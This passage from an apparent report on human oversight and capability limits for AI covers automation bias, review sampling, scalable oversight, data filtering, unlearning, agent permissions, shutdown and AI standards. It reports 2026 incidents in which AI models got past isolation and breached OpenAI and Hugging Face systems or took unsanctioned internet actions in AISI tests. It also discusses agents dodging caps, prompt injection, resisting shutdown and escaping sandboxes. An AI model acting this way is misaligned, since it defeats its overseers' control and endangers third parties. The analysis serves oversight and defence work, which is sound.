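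Their remedy is for independent auditors, preferably embedded in the company, to pick a piece of research and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. The team would need to understand the design thoroughly and know the findings well, but would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. If the team failed, it would have to stop work on that research until it had fixed the problem. This is still a proposal, but it would at least test whether the team understands its work, which a signature on an approval form does not.

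Even reviewers who know about a flaw may not correct for it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. For each of 12 pairs of applicants, participants chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers assigned 460 people to decide alone, 474 to use a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to use a "generic" AI that took both into account. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Its users knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

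In a hiring experiment, participants advised by a generic AI followed its advice as often as those advised by a fair AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. The researchers paid participants according to how well their chosen applicant performed, so some may have followed the generic AI because its advice looked profitable. Paying for performance makes the experiment more realistic, since employers also reward results. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

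The tendency to defer to a machine is called automation bias. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, explicitly mentions it, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Mentioning the bias may do little to reduce it, since a direct warning had little effect on the professionals in the experiment.

Some reviewers are present only to satisfy a rule and have no power to change the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm, however attentive its members were. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025),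 an international body of data protection authorities, warns more broadly that human oversight cannot adequately remedy a fundamentally flawed system.

### A worked example of review load

Suppose the shop's agent takes 4,000 actions a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, which is 4 errors a day. If each review takes 2 minutes, reviewing every action would take 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours, a day. The shop would need 17 people working eight-hour days to do it.

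The shop instead asks one employee to review a random 5% of the actions. That means 200 reviews, which take 6.7 hours. Each error has a 5% chance of falling in the sample, so the employee catches on average

4 × 0.05 = 0.2 errors a day,

even if she never misses one. She finds one error every five days, during which another 19 get through. The chance that her sample contains at least one of the day's four errors is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. On roughly four days out of five she reviews 200 actions and finds nothing wrong.

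That makes it hard to defend assuming a perfect reviewer, because people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic visual search experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to this effect, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce. Reading refund records is a different task from searching images, but the shop's errors are ten times rarer than the rarest targets in that experiment.

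Manheim and Homewood suggest measuring supervision as coverage × detection × remediation. Coverage is the share of cases that someone reviews, detection is the share of failures the reviewer notices, and remediation is the share of noticed failures that someone can correct. The following results for the shop assume that it can correct every error it finds.

| Reviewer | Coverage × detection × remediation | Average time between errors caught |
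|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 5% | 5 days |
| Misses 30%, as in the search experiment | 0.05 × 0.7 × 1 = 3.5% | 7 days |
| Notices 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 0.05 × 0.136 × 1 = 0.7% | 37 days |

Sampling is still useful for measuring the problem. Over 20 days the employee reviews 4,000 actions and, if she is careful, finds about 4 errors. From this, the managers can tell that the error rate is nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100, and they can see if it rises sharply. The sample therefore works as oversight, but it is nearly useless as control.

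Limits set in advance do better at prevention because they apply to every action. If the software blocks any refund above $50, four wrong refunds a day cost at most $200, whether or not anyone notices them. If the agent has no permission to delete customer accounts, it can't delete one by mistake. Limits can also direct human attention to the actions that matter. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 daily actions are irreversible and the software holds each for approval. Reviewing all 40 takes 80 minutes, which leaves the employee more than five hours to sample the rest. She is also more likely to think about 40 serious decisions than about 4,000 mostly trivial ones.

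The drawback is that someone must specify the limit correctly. The $50 rule does not stop a $40 refund to the wrong person, and an agent could get round it by splitting a $500 refund into ten parts unless another rule caps the total. Limits also need maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

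### Can people supervise systems more capable than themselves?

More staff, better training and real authority would reduce the failures described so far, but they might not help with a system far more capable than its supervisors. A supervisor can notice failures only if she can tell good work from bad. If the work is beyond her understanding, her approval is weak evidence of its quality. Training the system could make the problem worse by rewarding whatever wins her approval, including errors she cannot see.

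In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies this argument to institutions. He considers a superintelligent AI with limited governing authority, and argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal minds. A legislature can delegate power to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If the gap in ability were large enough, the AI would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood the AI.

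Rost also argues that safeguards which normally work independently would begin to fail together. If an auditor, a court and a regulator all need to understand a system to check it, and none can, having all three adds little. The argument is conceptual, covers an extreme case and does not establish how large the gap has to be. Rost also acknowledges that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models.

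The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never factor a very large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. Researchers working on "scalable oversight" try to extend this advantage to harder work by using tools, using other models and narrowing the task.

A tool can show people a fact they judge poorly on their own, as a speedometer does. More ambitiously, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes procedures by which a person could verify a model's claims without understanding how the model works. Its guarantees require knowing, for each application, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. For many kinds of work, nobody knows either rate.

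Other models can help by criticising the answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges the arguments. The method assumes that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, and its formal guarantees hold under idealised conditions. Experiments offer some support. According to the interactive-proof paper, judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the single adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

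Developers already use AI this way to some extent. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% used it to understand code changes or to guide their review. This helps reviewers handle the volume of code, but a reviewer who relies on the second model's explanation has to trust that model too.

Narrowing a task gives people questions they can answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes methods that split a hard evaluation into simpler parts, which people judge separately and then recombine. For problems that cannot be split, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using experts who can each rule out answers within their own field. For example, a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out a heart problem.

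The evidence so far suggests that weaker supervisors can judge stronger AI systems when the gap in ability is moderate and the work can be checked. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites research in which weaker models could judge stronger ones in some conditions, but failed when the gap became too large. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that checking a model's reasoning step by step works well in mathematics, where each step has a verifiable answer, but says it is too early to rank the methods for agents doing open-ended work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such a supervision protocol in production. Anthropic's classifier outperformed people at spotting dangerous commands, but anyone who read those commands carefully could see the danger, and judging work that no person understands is much harder.

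Unequal capability also affects limits set in advance, though less directly. The shop's $50 rule works even if nobody there can follow the agent's reasoning. But someone had to foresee which actions to block, and a more capable agent could find others that its supervisors never considered. Manheim and Homewood advise against assuming that control or oversight will be enough for autonomous systems whose risks nobody can list beforehand.

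## Which limits can be placed on capabilities, and do they hold?

Developers can keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, remove knowledge the model has already learned, restrict the tools and networks it can reach, restrict who may use it, or shut it down. The evidence on these limits is uneven. Researchers have tested data filtering in controlled experiments, but much of the recent evidence on isolation comes from accidents.

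### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford trained a set of language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that models learn from. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks.

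The stronger filter discarded all the rest. The team also used a weaker filter, but only for the last 50 billion tokens. It passed suspicious documents to a small classifier that could distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology. The weaker filter discarded about 5% of the documents at that stage, compared with 9% for the stronger one. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

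The team measured the result with questions on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, when guessing should score 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a second format in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored at chance level in that format.

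The more important test was whether someone could restore the missing knowledge. The team retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in up to 10,000 steps. This took 17 hours on two high-end chips. Filtering withstood over ten times as much retraining as the best methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is still a small amount, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more for little extra money. They expect the data to be the main expense. An earlier team spent more than $200,000 making the test questions and accompanying documents, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a good training set.

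That helps explain why Maiwald and colleagues could reverse filtering in protein models so easily. They already had the viral sequences they had left out. Filtering seems to protect much less when the missing material is in a database.

Lee and colleagues (2025) had similar success with language models of up to 500 million parameters, though they tried at most 500 steps of retraining. Even the larger models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size, had not been trained as chatbots and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. By 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered their data, but none had published exactly what they removed or how they checked the result. The experiments therefore support filtering as a method but provide little evidence about any particular product.

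Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, whereas a technical fact comes from a small number of documents. They also tried teaching their models false biology using scientific papers rewritten by another AI model, but this failed and often raised the filtered models' scores.

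Filtering prevents some legitimate uses, and it also requires the developer to decide what to leave out before training begins. If the developer finds a gap afterwards, it must train again or try to remove the knowledge from the finished model.

### Removing knowledge after training

Removing a capability after training is cheaper because the developer doesn't have to train a new model. In circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, the developer trains the model on a collection of dangerous text to push its internal activity in an unrelated direction, so that it can no longer use what it knows. The developer also trains it on a collection of harmless text to keep its internal activity on that text unchanged.

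Circuit breaking works about as well as filtering as long as nobody tampers with the model. It also covers a weakness of filtering, which doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a short scientific summary. Filtered models did well on these questions when they were given the summary, but models with circuit breaking still did badly.

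Knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking returned quickly when the model was retrained, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so the method had mostly hidden the knowledge. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could accidentally undo the protection. Earlier removal methods have done no better. A common explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues take from Jain and colleagues (2023), is that later training usually adds a thin wrapper around an ability and leaves the ability in place.

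Filtering and circuit breaking together did better across the attacks than either did alone, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied documents at the same time.

These results weaken the case for using unlearning on models that governments would run on their own equipment. The governments would hold the weights, and unlearning is weakest against someone who does. It is a more reasonable safeguard for a model that stays on the developer's machines, because outsiders cannot retrain the model unless the developer offers that service.

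### Restricting what an agent can reach

An agent's tools and permissions often matter more than its knowledge, since an agent with access to a bank account can empty it without rare expertise. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, sets controls according to what an agent can do. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) define capabilities as the actions a system can carry out on its own with its tools and resources. By this definition, taking away a tool removes a capability, though in this report it counts as a limit on access. They classify agents by action because many tools do the same thing, and because one tool can allow very different actions, such as reading a company's code and changing it.

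GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* sets out four steps. The team lists the agent's capabilities, then scores each associated risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, keeping the risks that reach the organisation's thresholds. It then adopts or adapts the recommended controls and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Level 0 controls are compulsory, Level 1 controls leave room for adaptation, and Level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. In an example from Khoo and colleagues, 10 of a research assistant's 38 possible risks reach the thresholds, leading to 17 controls.

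Suppose a small company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices in its inbox and pays them. Reading the inbox counts as file and data management, and paying counts as a business transaction. If the agent also answered suppliers on its own, that would add a third capability, official communication, and further risks. The table applies some of the framework's controls to this agent, using invented arrangements for the company.

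| What could go wrong | Control from the framework | Level | The company's arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a fraudulent email | Check inputs for hidden instructions | 0 | A scanner checks each message first |
| The same | Use a separate model to extract only the necessary fields | 2 | The agent sees the supplier, amount and due date, and nothing else |
| The agent makes a payment without authority | Let the agent propose payments and a separate controller execute them | 1 | The controller pays only listed suppliers, up to $2,000 |
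| The same | Require the user's explicit confirmation | 1 | The bookkeeper approves each payment |
| The agent leaks the bank password | Grant the minimum permissions | 1 | Only the controller holds the password |
| The agent deletes an invoice | Withhold write access unless it is strictly necessary | 1 | The agent can read the inbox but not change it |

The separate controller provides most of the protection here. Even if a fraudulent invoice completely fooled the agent, any payment would still go to a listed supplier. The bookkeeper's approval is a weaker protection, because Anthropic's paid testers refused few dangerous commands. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) also expects more capable and autonomous agents to increase automation bias, according to its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

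It is odd, then, that the controller is only a Level 1 control. A Level 0 control does require a person to confirm irreversible actions, but the framework applies it to agents that choose among several tools, so it might not cover an agent with a single payment tool. A company would be wise to treat the controller as compulsory anyway.

The thresholds can also exclude rare but disastrous risks. In the research assistant example, a risk must score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood to stay on the list. If our company used those thresholds and rated the theft of its bank password at 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, the risk would drop off the list and the framework would require no control for it. Multiplying the scores would keep it on the list, since its product of 15 is above 12, the product of the two minimums.

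Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically. Singapore's national guidance on agents nevertheless refers organisations to it for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. The framework's main idea, that an agent should not hold permissions it does not need, is old and sensible security practice. It is still unknown whether the scoring leads teams to the right controls.

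### Two failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on several of its models. The models had reduced safeguards, and controls were meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models gained internet access despite these controls and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

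OpenAI concluded in a technical report published in late August that alignment had failed as much as security, and that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach, as CyberScoop reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For the preceding weeks, when OpenAI could still have prevented the breach, the public depends mainly on the company's account.

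In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI promises tighter network restrictions, more confined execution, regular security tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central incident team. It also claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the company already had a useful safeguard but was not relying on it where it tested its most dangerous models.

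The second case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. From 25 to 28 July, it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. According to AISI, 17 of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its classifiers against cyber misuse.

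Scientific American reports that the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they did not break out of their sandboxes. They did exceed the intended scope of the test. With internet access, staying within that scope depended on the agents' own restraint, so the limit was behaviour control in the terms used here.

The institute declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it, but detection was much slower, as the activity had stretched over four days. AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real harm. In the most serious case, the agent targeted the maintainer of a software project, who rejected its code. He was effectively the last safeguard, although nobody had told him he was part of the test.

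Both organisations had weakened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. That makes sense for testing, but the most capable models may then have the fewest restrictions during tests for dangerous behaviour, so those tests need the strongest isolation.

### Restricting who may use a model

A developer can also limit who uses a model, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Such limits are quick to set up and easy to relax, but they are much harder to tighten after the developer has published the weights, because nobody can withdraw every copy.

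How long it is useful to restrict an ability to vetted users depends on how soon someone else publishes a comparable model. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open models lag six to twelve months behind closed ones, though the gap may have changed since. If those estimates are still roughly right, vetting users delays wide access to an ability by about a year at most, unless the developers of open models limit the same ability.

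Filtering could make vetting more precise. A filtered model can still use documents that people supply, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users, provided that its weights stay private. The developer could then remove someone's access by changing a permission. The developer would still have to choose trustworthy users and keep untrusted ones from supplying the same documents themselves.

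### Shutting a system down

A shutdown mechanism, or kill switch, is appealing because a system that is not running can do no harm. California's governor signed an executive order in September 2026 that raises the possibility of one. Shutdown is feasible when a single company runs a model on machines it controls, as the American export control order against Anthropic's models showed. However, it also cuts off everyone who depends on the system.

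A system is harder to shut down when it runs on many machines. A large AI service runs many copies of a model at once, often in several data centres. The software that manages the service restarts any copy that fails, so an operator has to stop that software as well as the copies. Agents may also have started tasks on other companies' machines, and some of those companies may be in countries where the operator's government has no authority.

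Suppose a model runs on 1,000 machines, and each obeys a stop order 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a shutdown order fails on some machines, the operator can check which ones are still running and send it again. But resending the order won't stop a copy that the operator doesn't know exists, so an accurate record of where a model is running is more useful than a slightly more reliable off switch. No one can keep such a record for a model with public weights.

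Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. In the British tests, according to Scientific American, agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Someone has to find and remove such things after the shutdown.

A sufficiently capable system might also resist being switched off, since it could not then finish its task. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that a broad class of learning agents can become indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working, and might disable it by accident while doing something else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes instead that the system treat a person's decision to switch it off as information about what people want. Both ideas shape the system's motives, so they are forms of behaviour control that support a capability limit.

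### Do limits weaken as systems become more capable?

Bostrom thought limits become less reliable as a system becomes more capable, because it can find more ways around them that the designers never considered. These may include persuading or deceiving the people who guard it. He therefore recommended using capability control only to supplement motivation selection.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave an earlier version in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could give the keepers advice that happened to set the prisoner free.

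The argument applies best to isolation, because a capable system can probe its sandbox for weaknesses. Engineers can use mathematical proof to rule out some flaws in the sandbox, but they can't prove that the system won't persuade a guard to help it. Data filtering is less vulnerable, although a better model might work out some of the missing information from general science. Restrictions on users depend mainly on the users' honesty and the security of the weights. Greater capability affects these restrictions mostly by making the model more tempting to steal.

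The failures of 2026 are consistent with Bostrom's argument but don't prove it. A highly capable model was mainly responsible for the breach at OpenAI, and one model, Mythos 5, accounted for nearly all the unsanctioned actions in the British tests. But five of the seven models in those tests took no such action. Mythos 5 may have differed from them in its propensities as much as in its capabilities, and the effects of the two can't be separated using the raw counts.

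People who favour limits can accept that every limit may fail eventually and still want several of them now. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attempts, and they fail independently, only 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. Independence is a large assumption, though. Suppose that 5% of attempts exploit a weakness that defeats all three at once. The share that succeeds is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

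or about 1 in 20. The shared weakness now accounts for nearly all the risk, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. The experiments with filtering and circuit breaking followed a similar pattern: the combination was better against most attacks, and one kind of attack defeated every version.

Layers of control are worth having when they fail for different reasons. For example, a payment controller whose decisions don't depend on the agent's reasoning backs up a trained refusal better than a second model with the same training would.

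The case for temporary limits is that they give people time to repair weaknesses, improve alignment or prepare for an ability to spread. I find this persuasive for vetting and filtering, which do cause a delay, even if nobody can say with confidence how long it lasts. But the benefit depends on how people use the time. At OpenAI, more than two months passed between the first appearance of the behaviour and the breach, and the company did not act on the warnings it had.

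## What do technical standards say?

A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree on how to describe, make or test something. Paper sizes and electric plugs follow standards, and committees are now writing them for AI systems. These standards could turn a vague duty, such as keeping a system under human control, into requirements that an engineer can build to and an assessor can check. The documents described here mostly concern people's ability to intervene in a system and how an organisation manages its risks.

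Two organisations, ISO and IEC, write the main international standards for AI through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. CEN and CENELEC write European ones. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes voluntary guidance.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The European Union gives companies a reason to follow some standards without requiring them to. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a particular law. Once they publish it, the Commission checks it against the law and may then list it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a listed standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which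 means the authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, following a published standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the law only if the Official Journal lists that standard. Otherwise, the standard is only good advice. A company may comply in another way, but it must then justify its approach to the authorities. Most companies would rather follow the standard, so the committee that writes it has considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

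### ISO/IEC: the ability to intervene

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) sets out the basic vocabulary. It defines controllability as the property that lets an outside person or system intervene. It defines autonomy far more narrowly than most people do, as a system's ability to change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A delivery robot that chooses its own route is therefore automated but not autonomous, because someone else decided that it should deliver parcels.

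The more detailed document is technical specification (TS) 8200, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). ISO and IEC publish technical specifications on subjects that are still developing, so it ranks below a full international standard. It sets two conditions for controllability:

1. The system can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
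2. The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

A state is a stage of operation, such as "charging" or "moving". TS 8200 recommends that every state be meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people (in a log, for example) and be reachable through a defined set of operations. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any state whose safety is uncertain. The worst is the "out of control state", in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions. Its listed causes include "system defection", which probably means a system defect.

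The controller acts through control points, such as a switch or a function in the software. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of these points and another takes them over. The transfer only changes who can stop or steer the system. Either side may be uncertain during the transfer, which also has drawbacks, including side effects and the time and energy it takes.

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, the British standards body BSI's page for the original proposal, is firmer than the published introduction to TS 8200. The proposal said an intervention "should be easily executable" within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, whereas the published introduction says this happens "ideally". Under the proposal, designers should also consider exactly where transfer of control has to be possible, while the published introduction notes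 only that they can. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "can" only a possibility. The body of TS 8200 does contain requirements, with further ones for systems that keep learning while in use, and it covers functional and non-functional testing.

TS 8200 deliberately leaves open who or what the controller is, so a system that only another AI can stop could still meet both conditions. It calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Controllability alone does not provide that oversight, since an organisation could build an excellent stop function without assigning anyone to use it.

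Even ISO and IEC documents use "control" in several senses. In TS 8200, it means comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting any difference. In their guidance on AI risk management, it means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk. A company that reports "controls" in the second sense has not shown that anyone can stop its system.

### ISO/IEC: management and human oversight

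ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that make or use AI rather than to particular AI systems. It covers establishing, running and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation handles AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). The standard dates from 2023, and a European edition followed on 18 March 2026.

Under this standard, an organisation sets its own limits. It assesses its risks, chooses controls and explains its choice, and one of the listed controls is to use each system as intended. Suppose one bank forbids its AI agents to make payments, and another allows payments up to $10,000. Both could be certified if they reached these decisions through a sound process and keep to them. The certificate is evidence that a bank manages its limits, but a customer would have to ask the bank what those limits are.

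Standard 42105 will give guidance on human oversight. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft from November 2025, with public comments open until 16 February 2026. No published edition is known. Even a finished version would be hard to enforce by itself, because guidance sets no requirements for an assessor to check.

### Europe: a standard on human oversight, late

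A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, is writing the standard that would explain how to provide the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the Act requires, among other things, that overseers understand a system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs when necessary and be able to stop the system safely. Some of these requirements are easier to test than others. An assessor can test a stop button in an afternoon, but testing whether an overseer is still alert after six months of correct outputs would take an experiment on people.

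The draft standard in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The overseer can disregard an output, override it, reverse it, or move the system to a safe state. Other clauses deal with the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and tests for automation bias. One covers cases in which it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time. This clause is sensible, since a rule that assumed intervention was always possible would encourage companies to install controls that nobody could use in time.

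The draft comes closest to a hard limit in its treatment of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It provides for technical means to prevent unreviewed identifications, and for reviewers to be competent and independent. Software limits access to the model's output when it withholds a match until someone has checked it.

The standards are well behind schedule. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then made a new request with a deadline of August 2026, when the Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Under these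 measures, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A month later the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

The standard on human oversight was also originally planned as part of a single document that covered logging and transparency too. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia still has that plan on its website, with comments closing in November 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that by May 2026 the first part covered only logging. Human oversight became the third part. DIN published the draft of that part on 7 August 2026, more than three years after the Commission's request, and took comments until 7 October.

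European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The original deadline allowed less than two years. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to bring the average down to four years. It also wants to clarify when it may use "common specifications", a fallback for cases where no standard is ready.

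Lawmakers have postponed the rules that the standards support. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, argued for the delay, saying companies should have standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect. Waiting for the standards is fair to companies, but it means that a standards committee that misses its deadline can delay the law.

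JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. One of the published standards, EN 18286, covers the quality management that the Act requires of companies. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and lists it as in force from 14 October. The standard's publication in the Official Journal is unconfirmed, so it may not yet give companies a presumption of conformity.

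A small group of established experts can finish a draft quickly, but outsiders then have less chance to influence it or even follow the argument. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who handles complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how the AI standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters more for these standards than for most, because decisions about how people may overrule a machine are partly political.

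### The United States: voluntary guidance and security controls

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*, a blog post by the company Speeki, highlights two of the framework's oversight provisions, which call for clear, documented responsibilities and for organisations to define, assess and document how people oversee their systems. Another provision, closer to a control, calls for the means to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people to be responsible for doing so. The framework sets no reaction time or pass mark, so each organisation judges its own compliance.

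NIST's catalogue of security controls is much more concrete. It includes "least privilege", the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions it needs. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of overlays, which select and adapt controls from this catalogue for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Many of these controls limit access, and an assessor can test them directly, for example by logging in with an agent's credentials and trying to open the payroll.

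In early 2026 NIST also began an initiative on standards for the security and identity of AI agents. Identity here means that other systems can tell which agent is making a request and on whose authority. Without that, an operator who wants to withdraw one agent's permissions may have to block every program that uses the same account. Neither the overlays nor the agent initiative is known to have produced a final standard.

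### How the documents compare

The table uses the report's distinction between limits on capability, limits on access and behaviour control. "Process" means that a document governs how an organisation works but leaves the organisation to decide what the system can do and is permitted to do.

| Document | Main term | What it limits | Can an assessor test compliance? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
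| ISO/IEC 22989 | Controllability | Nothing; it defines terms | No | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | No capability; it requires means of intervention | Yes, by trying to observe, stop and take over the system | Published April 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Process | Yes, but the audit covers the organisation | Published 2023; European edition March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Process | No; it gives guidance | Draft; comments closed in February |
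| European draft EN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Process, and access to unreviewed biometric matches | Partly; functions are easier to test than alertness | Draft; German comment period closed in October |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Process | Yes, by auditing the organisation | Published; listing in the Official Journal unconfirmed |
| NIST's risk framework | Human oversight | Process | Only against the organisation's own criteria | Published 2023; voluntary |
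| NIST's AI overlays | Security controls | Mainly access | Yes, control by control | In development |
| NIST's agent initiative | Agent security and identity | Mainly access | Not yet | Early work |

None of the documents in the table limits what a model can do, and none relies mainly on training a model to behave well. The security overlays, which started as a way to protect computers from intruders, come closest to capability control.

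### A worked example: stopping a robot and taking over

Suppose a warehouse robot carries shelves at 2 metres per second past the people who pack orders, and the operator wants to show that a supervisor can interrupt the robot and take over. TS 8200 suggests what the evidence should look like. The numbers in this example are invented.

The operator first lists the robot's states: charging, travelling, lifting, standing still with the load lowered (the safe state), and unreachable. A screen and a log show the current state. The control points are a red switch on the robot, a stop command sent by radio, and a handset for driving it manually.

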